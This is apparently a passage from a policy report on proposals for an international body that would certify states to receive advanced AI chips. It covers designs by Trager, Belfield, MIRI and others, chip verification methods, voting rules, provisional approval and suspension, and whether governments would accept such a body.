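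None of these studies compares secret with open votes. The Security Council votes in public, so a government that has paid for a vote can check that it got it. A secret ballot would make votes riskier to buy, but this is an argument from incentives that these studies do not test. Payments would also be hard to spot in the voting record, because most resolutions pass unanimously.

### How far this applies to chips

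These percentages don't predict how often a chip certifier would favour a friend. On average, a council seat was worth about $16 million a year in extra American aid, which officials could find without endangering anyone. A large chip approval is worth far more, which makes favouritism more tempting, but it may also help a rival's army, which gives defence and intelligence officials a reason to resist. The data don't show which effect would be stronger.

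The recipients also differ, since aid and IMF loans go mainly to poorer governments, while chips go to companies, often in rich countries. Unlike aid, chip exports involve sellers that lobby for approval and can lose billions of dollars if it is denied.

A country's usefulness would probably improve its treatment in chip certification too, as it did in several very different settings, under one government and under international bodies. Judging by the trafficking study, the step to watch is the one at which senior officials turn a technical finding into a rank. Carnegie's results carry over less well, because they come from a period when WTO rulings had more force.

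Researchers could test chip licensing for favouritism directly if BIS released the destination, date, type of buyer and outcome of each licence application. Five listed countries and one Emirati upgrade are too few to analyse, but BIS handles thousands of applications. Researchers could check whether approvals for a country rise when it joins the Security Council or pledges an investment, and fall back afterwards. If BIS also published its staff's findings, researchers could check whether buyers with similar security got similar decisions.

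## Proposals for an international body that certifies states for AI chips

No government has handed its chip licensing to an international body, so the designs for one remain proposals. They differ mainly in what the body would certify (a country's laws, its data centres or a single shipment) and in how much of the final decision the exporter would keep. Most describe monitoring in far more detail than the application process for outside states.

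### Countries, data centres or shipments

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met minimum standards. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that a country would fail if its rules were too lax or not enforced. They exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. This exclusion makes sense for regulating products but leaves a gap for chips, because a certified country's army could use the same processors.

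Certified countries would have to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. Banning chip exports to uncertified countries would be optional, so a chip-exporting country could be certified and still sell chips to anyone.

The summary does not describe how the organisation would withdraw a certificate, but since certification depends partly on enforcement, a country that stopped enforcing its rules would presumably lose it. The consequences would depend on the version adopted. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes a basic version, in which each participating country chooses its own trade restrictions, from a strong one, in which a country must write the restrictions into its law before it can be certified. Under the strong version, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the restrictions,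 rather than to enforce them as they normally do. A president also could not easily sell an exemption unless the law let him waive the restriction, as American trade laws often do.

Belfield proposes checking companies and data centres as well as laws. His International AI Agency would write safeguards for training the most powerful models and monitor whether developers followed them. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members could not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state that had not been found compliant. He does not say how many chips count as a large quantity. A buyer could avoid the restriction by splitting an order into smaller ones, unless someone tracked the total.

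Belfield also does not make clear whether the agency or the participating states would decide that a country qualifies. One passage refers to regulation that the agency has certified, and another to participating states reassessing a country that has come into compliance. A refused state would have to satisfy only the inspectors if the agency decides, but would also need the participating states' support if they do. Belfield gives no voting rule for that decision.

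The most restrictive design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require members to give a technical body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and wait for its approval. Members would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility.

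The MIRI draft comes close to barring outside states from receiving advanced AI chips. Only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and sales to non-members face a "presumption of denial". That presumption can be overcome, and the technical body would be the natural one to decide when, since it approves all transfers. But the articles on membership, training and chip facilities contain no standard that an outside state could meet and no way to apply, so its practical option is to join.

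The exception is Taiwan, which the draft suggests could accept inspections and declare itself bound without joining, much as it already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taiwan would then have a formal status, which it never had under the ozone treaty, but it would still not have a vote.

### Who decides and who can block

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would leave national governments to decide which states may receive chips. It proposes a "Pause Button" that could stop dangerously large training runs. Part of this is export control modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology. Members would agree on what to control and on the criteria, and each government's agency would issue or refuse licences. No common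 decision would bind all the exporters, so a state refused by one could try another.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter version. Members would share a list of countries under export control, "in effect requiring a license from an international authority". An exporting government acting on its own could then no longer approve a sale to a listed country.

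Under the MIRI draft, the technical body answers to an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The table shows how the four main designs divide the work.

| Design | Collects evidence | Makes the finding | Decides on supply | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The organisation, on each country's regulation | The organisation | Each exporter, under its own trade law | The organisation, if members ban chip exports to uncertified states; the exporter |
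| Belfield | The agency, through audits and remote checks | The agency, though members may reassess | Each exporter, but only for compliant states | The agency, by withholding its finding; the exporter |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Auditors and chip registries | National agencies, under shared criteria | National agencies | The exporter |
| The MIRI draft | The technical body and members' intelligence services | The technical body | The technical body | The United States or China |

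Under all of these designs, a state would need certification to receive advanced AI chips, but exporters could still refuse to sell to a certified state.

The choice of members matters as much as the division of work. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions with AI processors in only 30 countries, and an estimate that the United States holds about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. If votes were weighted by computing power, those two countries would control the body's decisions, while a rule of one vote per state would give most votes to buyers, who have an interest in easy conditions.

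### What a certifier could find out

A certifier needs to know where the chips are, who is using them and what for. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) group the available checks under these three questions and look at methods that could be in place within about a year. They focus on the US system but think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

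The simplest tool is a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction. Belfield would start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These reports would cover much of the market but miss Huawei's chips, and an outside state that failed certification would probably turn to Huawei. He would then add a chain of custody, so that if a chip disappears, the last company to hold it is responsible.

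The MIRI draft is stricter. Members would list the type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every large cluster, and update the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, which would stop an operator from reporting chips as scrap and selling them. Inspectors might also have to be able to get from an international airport to any cluster within 12 hours.

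A visit only shows where chips are on the day. Between visits, the certifier could check their location by timing how long each chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not answer a server in Berlin in under 70 milliseconds. Belfield puts the extra delay at a few microseconds, which is far too low, so the check should work better than he suggests. But because the method measures distance, it would have trouble telling whether a chip was in Singapore or just across a narrow strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centres.

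How the chips are used is the hardest thing to check. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to working. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips each customer rented and for how long, but these don't cover companies that use their own chips. Electricity use and heat can reveal a large data centre from outside, but not whether it is training an AI model or forecasting the weather. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

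Software can do better by looking at patterns inside the data centre. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. That may still be too low for a certifier. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden training runs, and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. Inspectors could tolerate that if they could investigate each alarm. But the 95 per cent figure comes from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the method on an operator that disguises its work.

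Readings from a meter built into the chip would be harder to falsify. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most half a per cent of the transistors on an H100, so there is room for them, but no working prototype exists. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's software.

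A certifier therefore cannot yet prove how much computing went into a model if the operator wants to hide it, especially if the operator splits the training among several providers. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. He based his ratings on published research, not his own tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Avellar and Grunewald give a shorter timeline, probably because a check on a company that wants to keep its American supplier does not have to withstand a hostile government.

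Ansari suggests, as a realistic standard, that the hardware should show when someone has tampered with it, even if it cannot prevent the tampering. A seal on a nuclear container works the same way. A seal deters tampering only if breaking it has consequences, so the certifier also needs the power to suspend chip supplies.

### A hypothetical application for 50,000 chips

Suppose an outside state asks for 50,000 H100 chips for one data centre. The certifying body has 30 members, including the main exporter. Its inspectors have visited the site and found that it meets the conditions. Whether the members approve the request depends heavily on the voting rule.

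| Rule | Needed to approve | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any of the 30 | 1 |
| Two-thirds, all 30 voting | 20 | 11 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast, six members abstaining | 16 | 9 |
| A favourable finding stands unless two-thirds of all 30 reject it | 11 standing by the finding | 20 |

Consensus is much harder to reach than it sounds. If each of 30 members had a 5 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, all 30 would agree only about 21 per cent of the time. Eleven objections would almost never occur. Real governments don't decide independently, and the suppliers' group showed in 2008 that small states may not dare to object. But the calculation shows why a large body that works by consensus will refuse many applicants that hardly any member opposes.

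The voting rule also determines which members can bargain with their votes. Under consensus, any member can ask the applicant for a favour in return for not objecting. Under a two-thirds rule, with 17 members in favour, eight against and five undecided, the applicant needs three of the undecided members to reach the 20 votes for approval, and its opponents need three to reach the 11 to block it. Those five governments can expect offers of investment, aid or votes elsewhere, all unrelated to the data centre.

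Under the rule in the last row, the votes of the same five are not worth buying. If all five joined the eight opponents, they would make 13, seven short of the 20 needed to overturn the inspectors' finding. The WTO uses a more extreme form of this rule, under which members adopt a dispute ruling unless they all agree not to. The drawback is that the inspectors' finding almost settles the matter, so anyone who wants to buy the result has a reason to pressure the inspectors.

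The exporter can still refuse the licence, even if the members voted 30 to none to certify the applicant. It can also wait until after the vote to ask for an investment, knowing that the applicant has already paid for the locks and inspections. The body could reduce this risk by requiring an exporter that refuses a certified state to publish its reasons and to refuse only on grounds related to compliance. This would make it harder to present a commercial demand as a security concern, though it would not force the exporter to sell.

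### Provisional approval, deadlines and suspension

An applicant may wait months for a decision, so the body could let it have some of the chips in the meantime. The safe number depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Belfield describes 10^26 operations of training as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about two months, while a provisional batch of 5,000 would take around 19. With a six-month deadline for the final decision, the applicant could complete less than a third of that training before the members voted.

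The same batch of five thousand chips would be far too large under the MIRI draft, which prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. The chips would pass that limit in six days. Provisional approval would make sense under this draft only if inspectors were on site from the start.

The body needs a rule for what happens when members miss a deadline. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, opponents can block approval by stalling. Counting it as approval may send 50,000 chips to a state whose case nobody has finished examining. A less risky rule would leave the provisional batch in place and publish the names of the members that had not voted.

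Certificates should also expire, as the ozone treaty's one-year exemptions did. But under consensus, every renewal gives each member another chance to ask for a favour. If certificates were permanent, one ally of the certified state could block their withdrawal, as with India's waiver. The body could avoid both problems by renewing a certificate each year if the inspectors' finding is favourable, unless 20 of the 30 members object.

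A state that falls slightly short of the standards should not lose its certification at once. The anti-money-laundering body FATF, one of the models for Trager and colleagues, has a middle category. According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025), countries in this category have committed to fixing particular weaknesses within agreed periods and are monitored more closely while they do. Angola, for instance, has been working through such a plan since October 2024.

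FATF also lets states defer their reports, a weakness that a chip certifier should not copy. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea chose to defer theirs, so a recent edition of FATF's *grey list* repeats earlier statements about them that may be out of date. A state that misses a report should receive no new chip shipments until it sends one.

Suspension has to be quicker than certification. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change certain limits immediately when waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The head of a certifying agency could similarly stop deliveries for 30 days while the members prepare to vote.

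Stopping deliveries does not affect chips that a state has already received. Belfield describes a possible remedy, in which each chip needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without it. Suspension would then affect delivered chips too, but the certifier, or anyone who hacked it, would be able to disable computers that might by then be running a hospital or a bank. Many governments would hesitate to buy chips on those terms.

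Some options are milder than switching chips off or refusing to supply them. Belfield suggests that exporters could sell chips with limited connections, which are hard to combine into a large cluster, to states that would not qualify for ordinary ones. Gomes mentions monitored cloud services with subsidised access as one example of a supervised alternative. These would suit states that cannot afford a data centre.

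### Would governments accept it?

The obvious objection is that the main exporter, the United States, would never give up control. It has little reason to submit to a vote when it can impose restrictions by letter, and its recent behaviour supports the objection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the repeal of the Diffusion Rule left the underlying legal powers intact, and that the US government later used them on AI models. A letter required the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

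Supporters can reply that under most of these designs the exporter could still refuse any state, but could no longer approve one that had not been certified. Washington, for example, could not have upgraded the UAE on its own. In return, other exporters would also turn away states that failed certification. At present the United States barely needs their help, because its own rules already cover nearly every advanced chip. Once there is a second source of comparable chips, it will need help badly but have less to offer. The bargain is therefore unlikely, because the best time to make it is before the exporter feels any need for it.

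A mixed design would require less of Washington. An international agency could publish findings on countries and data centres, and BIS could treat them as one factor in its licensing decisions. Harack says one advantage of jurisdictional certification is that it doesn't need a treaty, and Trager and colleagues think that a few major states could begin. BIS would still make the final decision, but everyone could see if it refused a country that the agency had passed or approved one that had failed. Alternatively, the agency could make the findings and a small group of exporters could vote on them. This would be quicker than a vote of 30 members, but buyers would have no say.

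Companies and armies would worry about inspectors stealing secrets, and the seriousness of this risk depends on what the inspectors need to see. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a training run above 10^22 operations must show the technical body all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices, and the system logs their access, but they can still remember ideas they see. A chip certifier could manage with much less access. The random inspections that Belfield proposes could be limited to looking for signs of tampering. Ansari mentions a proposal in which cloud providers count the hours each customer uses and raise a warning near a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

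The applicant could also have the right to reject particular inspectors, as states can at the IAEA. That right needs a limit, because Iran used it in 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

Rival governments in the same body may block each other's partners. This risk is greatest in the MIRI draft, which gives vetoes to the United States and China, the two governments with the strongest reasons to use them. They might also trade approvals, one American partner for one Chinese partner, with little regard for either applicant's security. The draft argues that no agreement can work without both countries and that a small council is more flexible. That may be true of a ban on superintelligence, where both governments would fear the same thing, but deciding which countries get chips is closer to ordinary rivalry.

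Belfield thinks his agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. This would avoid the deadlock but leave China free to supply any state that the agency refuses. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the same problem, because it works by consensus and includes Russia, which has held up new controls since invading Ukraine in 2022. Several members have partly got around this by adopting matching controls on chip technology outside the arrangement.

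The last objection is that AI changes faster than governments can meet to revise the rules. The MIRI draft cites a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model that needs 50,000 chips to train at the time of one annual meeting will need about 17,000 by the next. A body that fixed its limits in a treaty would soon approve orders it had meant to refuse.

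Al Ramiah and colleagues propose regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limits, and giving regulators the power to act quickly. They point to the EU, where the European Commission can update the computing thresholds in the AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. Members could likewise agree on the purpose of a limit and leave the number to technical staff. But a small change in the number can decide whether an order needs certification, so applicants would soon lobby the technical staff. Except in emergencies, a new limit should apply only to applications made after its publication.
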